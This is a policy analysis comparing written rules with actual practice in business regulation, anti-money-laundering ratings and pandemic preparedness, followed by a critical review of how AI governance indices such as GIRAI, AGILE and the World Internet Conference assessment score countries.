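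Firms in the same country reported very different times. Doing Business put the time to start a business in Ecuador at 65 days. Among the 265 Ecuadorian firms that reported getting an operating licence, the 10th percentile was 1 day and the 90th was 60 days, so at least nine in ten were faster than the official estimate. For construction permits, the median official time across all countries was 210 days, while firms reported an average of 59 days. The version published in 2015 gives medians of 177 days on paper and 30 in practice, according to *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), a summary by the Asian policy think tank LIRNEasia.

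Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found very little association between official and reported times across countries. The difference therefore matters for rankings, which would be little affected if companies everywhere took, say, a third of the official time. They estimated that as the official time for a construction permit rises from 77 days to 601, the reported time rises by only 2.7 days for a relatively fast firm, at the 25th percentile. For a slow firm, at the 90th percentile, it rises by 130 days, all of it at the lower end of the official range. In countries with more than one survey, a cut in official days was as likely to accompany longer reported waits as shorter ones.

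Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, an external review for the World Bank, note that expert estimates of the time needed to start a business have almost no correlation with the times reported in surveys of managers. They give three reasons why the sources could differ even if both were accurate. The estimates describe an imaginary firm, concern full compliance and come from experts, while the surveys describe real firms, ask about experience and rely on managers. Some of the mismatch also arises because one source asks about registering a company and the other about getting an operating licence. The surveys' average waiting time for permits also leaves out firms that built without one, because the question only covers firms that applied.

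Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett argue that the mismatch arises because firms in many developing countries do business through deals, not rules. A rule treats all companies with the same relevant features alike, while the result of a deal also depends on whom the owner knows, what the owner pays, or which intermediary the owner hires. Strict law combined with weak enforcement gives officials more to bargain over. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), a related study of African countries, found that the gap between official and actual conditions widened as the formal burden grew. Firms paid to avoid the official costs.

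*Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2022) tested the account on construction permits, using 136 national surveys with at least 30 usable answers each. It classed a permit as quick if it took less than 15 days and slow if it took more than 45. About a third of firms fell into each group, with the rest in between. Quick permits made up 83% of the total in Malaysia, which has a capable state, and 94% in Sudan, which does not. A short wait can therefore mean that officials work efficiently or that nobody checks the application.

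To separate the two, they added a measure of state capability on a scale from 0 to 10, built from the Worldwide Governance Indicators. Their estimate of what 100 extra official days do to the share of quick permits, in percentage points, is:

Change = 100 × (0.07 − 0.03 × state capability)

When the rules get stricter, the share of quick permits falls by 8 points in a country with a capability of 5, as expected. In a country with a capability of 1, roughly Sudan's level, it rises by about 4 points with these rounded figures and by 5 in the team's own calculation, so stricter rules there are associated with less apparent compliance. Kar and colleagues stress that the form of the equation is essentially arbitrary and that some surveys had barely more than 30 firms. The capability measure also consists of perceptions and has the usual weaknesses of such data.

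Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers (2016), in *Deals and Delays*, found that firms facing demands for bribes took about 1.5 times longer to get a construction permit, an operating licence or an electricity connection. This complicates the account that companies simply buy speed. Officials may delay a case to extract money, or slow cases may give them more occasions to ask. Either way, the fast firms probably owe their speed more to connections or to an absence of checks than to bribes.

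### Central banks, borrowed law and labour inspectors

Economists have found similar mismatches between written rules and practice outside permitting. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covers 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. It codes sixteen features of central bank law, including the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal, the bank's stated objectives and the limits on its lending to the government. It also counts how often the governor changed.

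Greater legal independence for central banks went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. Argentina replaced its governor 0.93 times a year on average, so a typical governor lasted about thirteen months, whatever term the law set. Turnover is a good indicator of practice because it is easy to count and hard to fake. But a low rate does not prove independence, since an obedient governor may stay in office for decades. High inflation can also cause governors to lose their jobs, rather than the other way around.

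In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard sorted 49 countries by whether they had developed their legal order internally or imported it. They divided the importers into countries that had adapted the foreign law or whose people already knew its principles, and countries where neither was true. They then compared the groups on "legality", a combined rating of such things as the courts, corruption and the risk of expropriation. How a country received its law mattered more for legality than whether the law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian family. Countries that had imported unfamiliar law without adapting it had the weakest legality.

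This is suggestive evidence for AI, since many governments are borrowing from the EU's AI Act. But the legality ratings came largely from outside assessors, who may have rated rich countries generously, and the researchers had to judge which countries had adapted the law they borrowed.

In *Enforcement Matters*, Ravi Kanbur and Lucas Ronconi (2018) collected data on how intensively countries enforce labour law and found that countries with stricter laws tended to enforce them less. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country's law scores 0.8 for strictness and inspectors reach 20% of employers, while another's scores 0.5 and inspectors reach 50%. Multiplying the two gives 0.16 for the first country and 0.25 for the second, so the country with the weaker law protects workers more. An index of statutes alone would rank them the other way round. The correlation does not show that strict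 laws cause weak enforcement, since a poor country with a small inspectorate may also have inherited a demanding labour code.

### The pandemic as a test

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic began. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Their researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, covering prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms and the wider risk environment. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54.

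The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first overall, but by the end of 2021 the country had recorded about 2,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with about 10 in New Zealand. In an early study, Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared the index with the performance of the OECD's member countries, most of them rich, and concluded that it did not predict their responses. Other early studies found that countries with higher scores had recorded more deaths. The overall score also hid a relevant weakness, since the index ranked the United States 175th for access to health care.

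Recorded deaths are a poor outcome measure because countries with good laboratories and death registers record a larger share of their deaths, and the index gives points for those same capacities. Suppose 1,000 people per million die in one country, which records 90% of the deaths, and 3,000 per million die in another, which records 20%. The official figures would be 900 and 600, and the safer country would look worse. Age also distorts the comparison, because COVID-19 killed mostly older people and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations.

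Later studies corrected for both problems and reached different conclusions. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *The Lancet*, estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021 and took age into account. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and these outcomes, but countries where people trusted the government and one another had lower infection rates. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period. They compared each country's total with the number expected for its age structure and controlled for income. After these adjustments, countries with higher preparedness scores had lower mortality.

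The second result depends on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the association did not reappear. Some members of their team had also helped to build the index. Bad counting probably produced the early finding that prepared countries did worse, but the evidence that they did better is weak. Poor counts of AI incidents could distort comparisons between countries in the same way.

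### Why governments adopt rules they do not apply

In *Building State Capability*, Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock (2017) use the term isomorphic mimicry for a pattern in which a government gains aid, investment or approval by creating an agency that resembles a successful one abroad. The term comes partly from biology, where some harmless snakes gain protection from having the colours of venomous ones. Outsiders can see an agency's statute and organisation chart within months, but may need years to learn whether it does anything. If they reward appearance, officials have little reason to do the harder work of making the agency function.

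Andrews and colleagues add that copying can do damage. They call this premature load bearing, after a structure that has to carry weight before it is strong enough. Inspectors given fifty new duties and no new staff learn to just sign forms, and companies learn that the forms are enough. Kar and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that a country like Sudan might achieve more of the public purpose of its construction rules by drastically simplifying them. But in Uruguay, where companies mostly comply, looser rules would involve a trade-off between the public interest and the ease of doing business.

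A gap between law and practice can have causes other than mimicry. A government may compromise by passing a strict law to satisfy trade unions and funding few inspectors to satisfy employers. Or enforcement may start later than the law, as in the EU, where AI companies had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. Repeated measurement helps separate these explanations, because a gap caused by delay should shrink as regulators hire staff and open cases, while a gap that suits everyone involved will last.

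### The case for scoring documents

Written rules are much cheaper to study than practice. A few experts per country can describe a standard hypothetical case, whereas a representative survey needs hundreds of interviews. In *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group says that relying on hypothetical cases and experts helped the Bank publish 17 annual volumes of *Doing Business* on an acceptable budget.

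Anyone who doubts a legal score can also check it against the law, as Spamann did in showing that shareholder-rights scores were wrong. Outsiders have no similar way to check a manager's memory of a permit or an expert's reasons for giving a regulator three points out of five.

Governments can also change written rules directly. A minister would know what to propose after learning that the law does not require companies to report AI incidents, but not after learning that trust in government is low. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that the Doing Business rankings encouraged competition between countries and led many governments to start reforms, some of which went beyond what the rankings covered. But the same incentive can produce cosmetic changes. Alfaro and colleagues report that some governments adjusted minor technical points that could raise their rank with little effort.

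A legal score is a reasonable first measure in countries where governments generally follow the law. Evidence on central banks supports this, because legal independence went with low inflation in those countries. For AI, the score still needs to be checked against practice, since a state that runs its tax office well may have almost nobody who can examine a large model.

### Three scores for one economy

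After the World Bank ended Doing Business, it designed a replacement called Business Ready, or B-READY, that measures rules and experience separately. Alfaro and colleagues had recommended collecting more data from real firms and dropping the overall ranking. The new project covers ten topics, including business entry, labour, taxation and the settlement of disputes, and produces its scores in four steps:

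1. Specialists in each topic complete questionnaires on the regulatory framework, which consists of the rules a company must follow, and on public services, such as online registries and the institutions that help companies to comply.
2. Companies answer the Enterprise Surveys, which supply the data on operational efficiency. This is how easily firms deal with the rules and services in practice.
3. The team gives each economy a score from 0 to 100 for each topic under each of these three headings, or pillars. That makes thirty scores.
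4. The team averages the ten topics within each pillar, which leaves one score for rules, one for services and one for efficiency.

The World Bank's *General Methodology* sets out which data come from experts and which from companies, and eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, describes the scoring. The first edition, in 2024, covered 50 economies. They averaged 65.5 for rules and 49.7 for public services, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. Hungary scored highest for rules, Estonia for services and Singapore for efficiency.

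The December 2025 edition of B-READY covers 101 economies. It drew on nearly 5,000 local respondents and 58,000 companies, and the World Bank planned a fuller edition with 164 economies for 2026, according to Asia-Plus' *World Bank assesses global business climate* (2026). The World Bank's *B-READY 2025 report* (2025) describes a "public services gap" and an "efficiency gap", meaning that scores for services and for efficiency are on average lower than scores for rules. Efficiency was 10% lower across all the economies, according to *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*, an analysis by the business organisation Macedonia2025.

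The averages hide opposite patterns. The Inquirer's *Ease of doing business* reported that the Philippines was in the top quarter for rules, around the middle for services and in the bottom fifth for efficiency. Hong Kong was in the top 20 for efficiency but only in the second fifth of economies for rules and services, according to its government's *Govt responds to World Bank report* (2025). A single average could have given the two places similar totals, even though they need different reforms.

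Comparing the pillars with one another is harder than comparing countries within a pillar. The contents page of the World Bank's *Business Ready 2024* (2024) lists the finding that most economies scored higher on efficiency than on the average of the other two pillars, which seems to contradict the 2025 edition. Both findings can be true. If an economy scores 65 for rules and 50 for services, an efficiency score of 60 is above their average of 57.5 but below the score for rules. A 10% gap also doesn't mean that companies ignore a tenth of the law, because the pillars are based on different questions and the team chose how many points each answer earns.

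B-READY also assesses regulation mainly from the company's side. An AI version would need to ask the people the rules protect, such as job applicants, whether they received an explanation or could challenge a decision.

### Two ratings for one set of duties

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, separates law from results more sharply. Since 2013, it and nine regional bodies have used the same method to evaluate countries. For each of the FATF's 40 recommendations, experts from other governments rate a country's laws, regulations and institutions as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.

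The experts then rate how effectively the country achieves 11 goals, called "immediate outcomes", such as supervisors monitoring banks according to risk, or investigators using financial intelligence. Each rating is high, substantial, moderate or low. Passing a law does not improve the rating by itself, since the country has to show that its system achieves the goal, given the risks it faces. Poor ratings for either laws or effectiveness can lead to closer monitoring. A country qualifies for review if, for example, it has at least 20 ratings in the bottom two grades for its laws, or low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

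In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, the FATF (2022) compared the two sets of ratings for 120 jurisdictions. The table gives the average share of ratings in the top two grades.

| Group or subject | Laws and institutions | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |
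| Transparency about who owns companies and trusts | 52% | 9% |

The gap is 55 percentage points overall. Even FATF members, which include the largest financial centres, achieved fewer than half of the outcomes to a substantial degree. The FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws. One sign of this is that, in a sample of 59 countries, nearly two thirds had completed a national risk assessment in the year before the evaluators' visit.

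Some of the gap comes from how the FATF calculated it. The ratings for laws include improvements that countries made after their evaluation, but follow-up reports do not reassess effectiveness, so the comparison sets recent laws against older practice. On the recommendation about assessing risk, for instance, the share of countries in the top two grades rose from about half to 75% through follow-up reports alone. Part of the rest comes from the cut-off, because the table counts a "moderate" rating as a failure even though it means that a country achieves a goal to some extent.

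The Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss anti-corruption organisation, puts both sets of ratings on a percentage scale so that partial success counts. JD Supra's *The Basel AML Index 2022* (2022) gives that year's averages as 66% for laws and 29% for effectiveness, a gap of 37 points, which is smaller but still large.

The Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) reports that compliance with the 40 recommendations rose by an average of 12 percentage points between evaluation and follow-up in 113 jurisdictions. Average effectiveness fell from 30% in 2021 to 28% in 2024, which the institute describes as a decline. But the number of evaluated jurisdictions grew from 115 to 178 in that time, and those already in the data kept their old ratings. The average fell because the newly added jurisdictions scored slightly lower, so the fall is not evidence that any country got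 worse.

Outside pressure moves the legal ratings most. Mauritius gained 52 points and Botswana 50, and both have been on the FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Pakistan was also on the list in September 2022. By then, according to figures in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, it had become compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 recommendations, but its effectiveness was rated moderate on one of the 11 outcomes and low on the other ten. Either mimicry or real reform would produce this pattern, because nobody had rated Pakistan's effectiveness again since its full evaluation. The FATF plans shorter intervals between evaluations in its next round, which should make it easier to tell mimicry from reform.

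A similar double rating would suit the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Evaluators could give one grade for the text of Article 55 and the powers to enforce it, and another for whether the AI Office learns of serious incidents early enough to act. They could base the second grade on case files and interviews with companies. They would have to renew both grades on the same date.

Even a good effectiveness rating would not measure harm. The Basel Institute on Governance acknowledges that critics of the FATF point out that many countries with high ratings for both laws and effectiveness are favourite places to hide and spend stolen money. Supervisors in these countries may do everything the evaluators look for without stopping that money from arriving.

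## Reading the existing AI governance indices

The FATF rates a country's anti-money-laundering laws separately from their results, but none of the main AI indices does this for AI. Several organisations compare how countries govern AI or how ready they are to use it, but they use similar labels for very different data. One index has a heading called "AI Governance Effectiveness" that includes public trust in AI. In another, a training workshop counts as evidence that a government has implemented its policy. Anyone using a ranking therefore needs to know which indicators went into it, how much each one weighs, and whether the data cover only written rules or also implementation and safety outcomes.

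### How the Global Index on Responsible AI awards points

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), known as GIRAI, is the largest of these data collections and covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa produces it, with funding mainly from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British government. Researchers in each country searched for public evidence dating from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, and three layers of reviewers checked their work. The researchers assessed 376 frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), 828 government initiatives and 615 initiatives by civil society organisations.

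GIRAI has 38 indicators. Seventeen cover policy topics, such as children's rights, impact assessments and public procurement. Five cover civil society, and fifteen are "enabling conditions", background measures from other sources, such as the rule of law and cybersecurity. The last is a penalty for harmful government use of AI.

The scoring rules for the policy topics appear in a companion document by Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*. A country can earn up to 22 points on each topic:

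- up to 12 points for the type of document, with 7 for a guideline and 1 for a draft
- 1 point if the document applies across sectors
- 1 point if the government consulted outsiders
- up to 1 point for practical provisions, such as a responsible body or a monitoring plan
- up to 1 point for covering the main issues within the topic
- 2 points for each related government initiative, up to a maximum of three initiatives

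Legal force has little effect on a country's score, although Adams and colleagues stress that 78% of the topics covered by frameworks in the Global South rest on non-binding documents, against 42% in the Global North. Where a type of document can be either binding or voluntary, the binding version earns one extra point. A country that adopts a law earning all 16 points available for a framework, but does nothing to apply it, would score 16 out of 22, or 73%. A country that issues a voluntary guideline worth 9 points and runs three workshops worth 6 in total would score 15 out of 22, or 68%.

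The index sorts the topics into five areas, each worth 20% of the total: the inclusion of disadvantaged groups, ethics and the environment, work and training, safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within an area, policy counts for 60%, enabling conditions for 30% and civil society for 10%. Because some areas have more indicators than others, single indicators can have surprising weights. "Safety and security" is one of four policy topics in its area, so it counts for 3% of the total (20% × 60% ÷ 4). The share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources is one of two enabling conditions in its area, so it also counts for 3% (20% × 30% ÷ 2). When Adeleke and colleagues left out one indicator at a time, removing the electricity measure changed countries' ranks the most.

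### What counts as implementation

GIRAI's best-known finding is the gap between frameworks and action. Across 135 countries and 17 topics, Adams and colleagues found an adopted framework in 42% of country-topic pairs. They found evidence of implementation in only 55% of those pairs, and in 45% of those in the Global South.

A case here is one topic in one country, so a single law can account for many cases. The researchers accepted three EU laws, including the AI Act, as binding frameworks on ten topics for every EU member they assessed. These cases make up about a fifth of the total in the 55% calculation. But the researchers looked for implementation only at national level, so supervision by the AI Office in Brussels would not count for any member state, even where the Commission is the enforcer. Many of the AI Act's duties were also not due to start until after the study period, so some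 of the European gap reflects the legal timetable.

A framework counts as implemented if there is at least one related government activity. The researchers accepted algorithmic audits, dedicated budgets, independent oversight bodies and public registers of AI systems, but they also accepted weaker evidence, such as training programmes, advisory groups and awareness campaigns. The weaker evidence was much more common. Of the 104 countries with at least one adopted framework, 70 had held training courses or workshops. Only 28, about a quarter, would pass a test that required an independent oversight body. Just 23 had standards or certification schemes, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation.

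Adams and colleagues present Brazil as a good example, and its record shows how broad the definition is. They cite two pieces of evidence on labour protection, a ministry working group on AI's effect on employment and a public hearing on AI and the job market. Both could lead to better protection for workers, but neither requires an employer to do anything. The evidence on public procurement is more substantial, because five agencies built an online platform to help public bodies buy AI systems.

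The 55% figure probably overstates how often governments supervise anyone, because so much of the evidence is training. Other errors lower the figure. A regulator that inspects companies without publishing the results would appear inactive, and governments differ in how much they publish. In a foreword to the report, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme attributes low implementation scores in developing countries to weak bargaining power and shortages of money, infrastructure and technical staff. He warns against reading low scores as a lack of ambition.

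Even perfect records of government activity would not show whether companies comply. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that GIRAI does not directly assess whether measures achieve their aims or how AI systems affect people, and Adams and colleagues add that it does not assess the conduct of AI companies. Of the five links between a rule and its effect, GIRAI covers written rules in detail and offers some evidence on regulatory capacity and enforcement activity, but it does not cover the rest.

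### Recalculating the ranking

The published scores are detailed enough to recalculate the final ranking. The formula is:

Score = (0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × penalty

To set the penalty, researchers looked for credible evidence that a government had used AI in any of seven harmful ways, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and discriminatory public services. One category of harmful use multiplies the score by 0.96, two by 0.93, three by 0.91, and four or more by 0.90. For the Netherlands, the weighted sum is 0.6 × 76.5 + 0.1 × 57.9 + 0.3 × 85.2 = 77.2, and the 0.90 multiplier lowers it to a final score of 69.5.

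| Country | Policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Before penalty | Penalty | Final score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 71.2 | 42.9 | 94.1 | 75.3 | None | 75.3 | 1 |
| Italy | 73.9 | 51.7 | 77.3 | 72.7 | None | 72.7 | 2 |
| France | 72.8 | 57.7 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 7% | 70.3 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 76.5 | 57.9 | 85.2 | 77.2 | 10% | 69.5 | 5 |
| Germany | 72.7 | 46.1 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 7% | 69.0 | 6 |
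| China | 50.9 | 33.3 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 10% | 43.6 | 42 |

Norway leads the final ranking because it has the highest score for enabling conditions and no recorded harmful use. Before the penalty for harmful use, it is behind the Netherlands and France. On policy alone, it is also behind Italy and Germany and comes fifth. Norway is a peaceful, rich country with strong courts and clean electricity, and most of that was true before AI policies existed.

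Adeleke and colleagues also recalculated the ranking with other weights and scaling methods, and Norway stayed first throughout the range they published. But they applied the penalty in every version, so this test does not show how much the result depends on the penalty.

The penalty is small and grows more slowly as a country's record gets worse. A fourth category of harmful use adds one percentage point, and a fifth adds nothing. The penalty doesn't depend on scale, so a local trial and a nationwide surveillance system in the same category would count equally. China and the Netherlands both receive the maximum penalty of 10%, but the Netherlands loses 7.7 points and China 4.8, because the penalty is a percentage of the score and the Netherlands scores higher. If no country were penalized, China would rise only from 42nd to 36th.

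Adams and colleagues concede that a government that commits serious violations can still score relatively well. They also warn of detection bias, since researchers can find more violations in countries that disclose more about their AI systems or have a freer press. This may partly explain why the Dutch government's penalty is as large as the Chinese government's. The penalty is more useful as a list of documented cases in 35 countries than as a measure of which governments misuse AI most.

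### AGILE and the size of the AI sector

A group of Chinese research institutes produces the AI Governance International Evaluation Index, known as AGILE, with funding from China's national and Beijing city governments. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, scored 40 countries on 43 indicators, using data up to early 2025. They grouped the indicators into 17 dimensions and four pillars, and gave each pillar a quarter of the total:

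- **AI development** covers research papers, patents, data centres, supercomputers and private investment.
- **Governance environment** covers the number of reported AI incidents and general measures of how well the country is governed.
- **Governance instruments** covers strategies, governance bodies, principles, standards, impact assessments, laws and participation in international bodies.
- **Governance effectiveness** covers public understanding and acceptance of AI, inclusion, openness of data and models, and research on AI governance.

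The index is based on the principle that governance should match a country's level of AI development. But the researchers average the two instead of calculating how well they match, so a country can raise its overall score by building data centres.

The fourth pillar does not measure effectiveness in the ordinary sense. Its data include school maths scores, surveys of how much people trust AI companies with their data, the share of young women who can program, and the number of popular open models. None of the 43 indicators covers inspections, investigations or fines. Poorer countries average slightly higher than rich ones on this pillar, 46 against 43, partly because their populations are more optimistic about AI. A government's score would fall if a scandal led a well-informed public to distrust AI.

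The averaging also produces uneven weights. The governance environment pillar has only two dimensions, and one of them consists of a single indicator, the number of reported AI incidents. Incidents therefore count for 12.5% of the total. AI legislation is one of seven dimensions in its pillar and counts for about 3.6%, which is less than public acceptance of AI at 5%. A country with few recorded incidents gains points even if the number is low because few journalists report failures.

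Rich countries average 55 on the index overall, and other countries average 45. The pillar on AI development adds six points to this gap and the one on governance instruments adds five, while the other two together reduce it slightly. Zeng and colleagues note that scores generally rise with income per head, but that some poorer countries do well and some richer ones do not.

China ranked first in 2025 and the United States second, the reverse of the previous year. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to looser policy on AI legislation, including the repeal of Executive Order 14110. Yet their scoring notes list the United States as an example of a country that earns full marks for having comprehensive AI laws. The indicator for such laws is one of three in its dimension, so it carries about 1.2% of the total. Halving a country's score on it would lower its total by about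 0.6 points before rescaling. Unless the two countries were almost level, other changes must have contributed to the change in ranking.

Some indicators in AGILE do not distinguish between countries. All 40 countries have published a national AI strategy, so they all earn the same marks for having one. Where data are missing, the researchers estimate them from the previous year's figure and average growth, or from the country's scores on related indicators. They acknowledge that small fluctuations can change a score considerably when data are scarce, and they combine several sources to reduce this problem.

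Commentary on the AGILE index can suggest that it covers more than it does. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) introduces the index shortly after stating that many middle-income countries struggle with enforcement. That may be true, but the index does not provide evidence for it.

### A readiness assessment that asks for records of action

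*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a newer assessment published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, came closer to measuring enforcement. It covers 24 countries and concerns the most capable AI models and the systems built on them. Yi Zeng, who leads the AGILE team, leads the project with two academics from Renmin University and Cambridge, and several AGILE researchers helped to write the report, so the two assessments are not independent.

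The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to place it in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest), on each of 22 indicators. They set no weights and published no totals or ranking. They distinguish adopting a rule from implementing it, and for questions about implementation they required a record of action between January 2024 and August 2026.

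On the indicator for laws and policies, for example, a country with only a national strategy and a set of ethical principles is in tier C. Any one of several kinds of AI rule moves it to tier B, and an investigation or a decision about a specific AI product moves it to tier A. Tier S requires a general AI law in force, duties for general-purpose or similar models, provisions on AI-generated content, a strategy, ethical principles, and a penalty, ban or other decision on a specific product.

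This is a better test of practice than a count of documents, but the lower thresholds are easy to meet. A bill that a government has submitted to parliament counts as a rule for tier B, and one regulatory meeting about a product is enough action for tier A. The report treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", so a country could reach that standard on laws and policies with an unpassed bill and a meeting. A yes-or-no question also cannot distinguish a regulator that has taken one decision from one that has taken a hundred.

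About two thirds of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting AI standards, and more than half had them for laws and policies. The share was about 40% for responding to incidents, a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses, and a fifth for controlling risky deployments. Governments have found it easier to write standards than to build systems for finding out when something goes wrong. A quarter of this sample is only about six countries, and just three of the 24 are lower-middle-income or low-income.

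Some of the evidence comes from companies. A country gets credit, for example, if a domestic developer publishes the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The United States and China therefore benefit from having large AI laboratories, whether or not their governments required the tests. The World Internet Conference says that the report excludes military AI, that the sample does not support conclusions about other countries, and that a failure to find evidence does not prove that an arrangement is absent. It also tells readers not to interpret the results as a ranking.

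### Readiness and democratic values

Three other indices have different purposes. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, assesses how prepared governments are to adopt and govern AI. Its 2025 edition covers 195 countries with 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. A country can score well because its ministries have good data and skilled staff, which help them use AI but do not show that anyone checks the results. CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* identifies governance capacity, data foundations and skills as the main differences between countries. That finding is partly built in, since governance is part of the total score.

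The OECD.AI Index, published in 2026, tracks how far governments have followed the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. According to Adeleke and colleagues, its indicators cover the policy environment, infrastructure, research, jobs and skills, and international cooperation. Implementation in this index means that governments do what the OECD advises, such as investing in research. This differs from enforcing duties on companies, and a government could make progress on much of the list without ever inspecting an AI system.

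The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation in Washington, publishes the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index, which compares national policies and practices with democratic values, fundamental rights and the rule of law. Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* reports that the 2025 edition covers 80 countries and that implementation and enforcement remain the main challenges. Zeng and colleagues note that the index now includes a measure of support for the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Signing a treaty is a commitment, so this measure belongs with the written rules, although the country reports can add useful detail about practice.

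Better-known rankings, such as Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, mainly measure the strength of a country's AI sector or its readiness to adopt the technology, so they have even less to do with oversight.

### Why the same country lands in different places

GIRAI and AGILE rate some countries very differently, mostly because they use different indicators. A reader might suspect political bias, especially because the Chinese state funds AGILE, which ranks China first. The difference in indicators need not reflect bad faith, although choosing them was a judgment.

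| Country | GIRAI 2026 rank (of 135) | Policy score | Enabling conditions | Penalty | AGILE 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 3 | 66.5 | 89.8 | None | Governance instruments lag behind AI development |
| United States | 27 | 51.1 | 73.0 | 7% | 2nd of 40; strong on all four pillars |
| South Korea | 37 | 42.5 | 76.5 | 4% | Strong on environment and instruments, weaker elsewhere |
| Singapore | 40 | 36.8 | 76.1 | None | Strong on all four pillars |
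| China | 42 | 50.9 | 48.5 | 10% | 1st of 40; strong on all four pillars |

The United States and China have almost the same GIRAI policy score. Their total scores before penalties differ by 8.9 points, and 7.3 of those points come from enabling conditions, which include measures of democracy, labour rights and access to public information. Including these measures makes sense if oversight needs independent courts and a free press, but they provide little information about AI regulators in particular. AGILE gives less weight to the general quality of government, and a quarter of its score is for AI development, which helps both countries.

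Singapore ranks just above China in GIRAI, although its policy score is 14 points lower and China is ahead before GIRAI applies its penalty. Singapore relies heavily on voluntary guidance and testing tools, and its civil society score is only 3.3 out of 100. AGILE places it among the all-round leaders because the index rewards the existence of principles, standards and governance bodies and gives no separate weight to civil society activism.

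South Korea shows how a country's score can depend on when an index collects its data and how many topics the index covers. When Zeng and colleagues collected their data, South Korea's AI Basic Act had passed but was not in force, so they gave the country half marks for a comprehensive law. GIRAI distinguishes adopted frameworks from drafts, but it spreads its policy score over 17 topics, and a strong general law may add little to the scores for topics such as language diversity or public procurement. Both indices stopped collecting data before the Act took effect in January 2026, so neither shows how South Korea applies it.

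The contrast between GIRAI and AGILE is most striking for Ireland. In GIRAI, EU law covers ten of the 17 policy topics for every member state, and the top ten countries are all European. AGILE also gives EU members full marks for a general AI law, but it puts Ireland in a group of countries whose governance tools lag behind their AI research and industry. These results are compatible because Ireland can have more AI rules than most countries and still have fewer than its large technology sector calls for.

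The indices also differ in whether they count state and provincial law. GIRAI and AGILE count only national rules and EU law, so California's SB 53 would not raise the United States' score in either. The World Internet Conference allows state and provincial rules to count. GIRAI and AGILE will therefore understate the regulation that companies face in federal countries whose states actively regulate AI.

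GIRAI and AGILE both include data from the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, so when both rate a country as well governed, the agreement partly reflects this shared source.

### Matching an index to a question

| Index | Question it can help to answer | How far the evidence reaches |
|---|---|---|
| GIRAI | Which AI policy topics has a government addressed, in what kind of document, and with any public activity? | Written rules, with some evidence on capacity and enforcement |
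| AGILE | How do a country's AI sector and its formal governance tools compare with those of other countries? | Written rules, plus counts of reported incidents |
| World Internet Conference | Has a country taken a particular step, such as opening an investigation or receiving an incident report? | Enforcement activity, recorded as yes or no |
| OECD.AI Index | How far has a government followed the OECD's advice on AI? | Written rules and public resources |
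| Oxford Insights | How ready is a government to use and govern AI? | Written rules and general government capacity |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | How well do national AI policies fit democratic values and rights? | Written rules, with country reports on practice |

None of the six indices includes a compliance rate. Only AGILE measures harm directly, and its measure depends on how many incidents reach public databases.

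An index's individual answers are often more useful than its total score. Someone studying incident reporting in South Korea, for example, could start with the World Internet Conference's questions on whether an official channel exists, whether the law requires reports, whether near misses count and whether the authorities have handled a specific case. South Korea's overall rank in any index would not answer these questions. The researcher would then ask the regulator how many reports it received, how many staff read them and what those staff did next.

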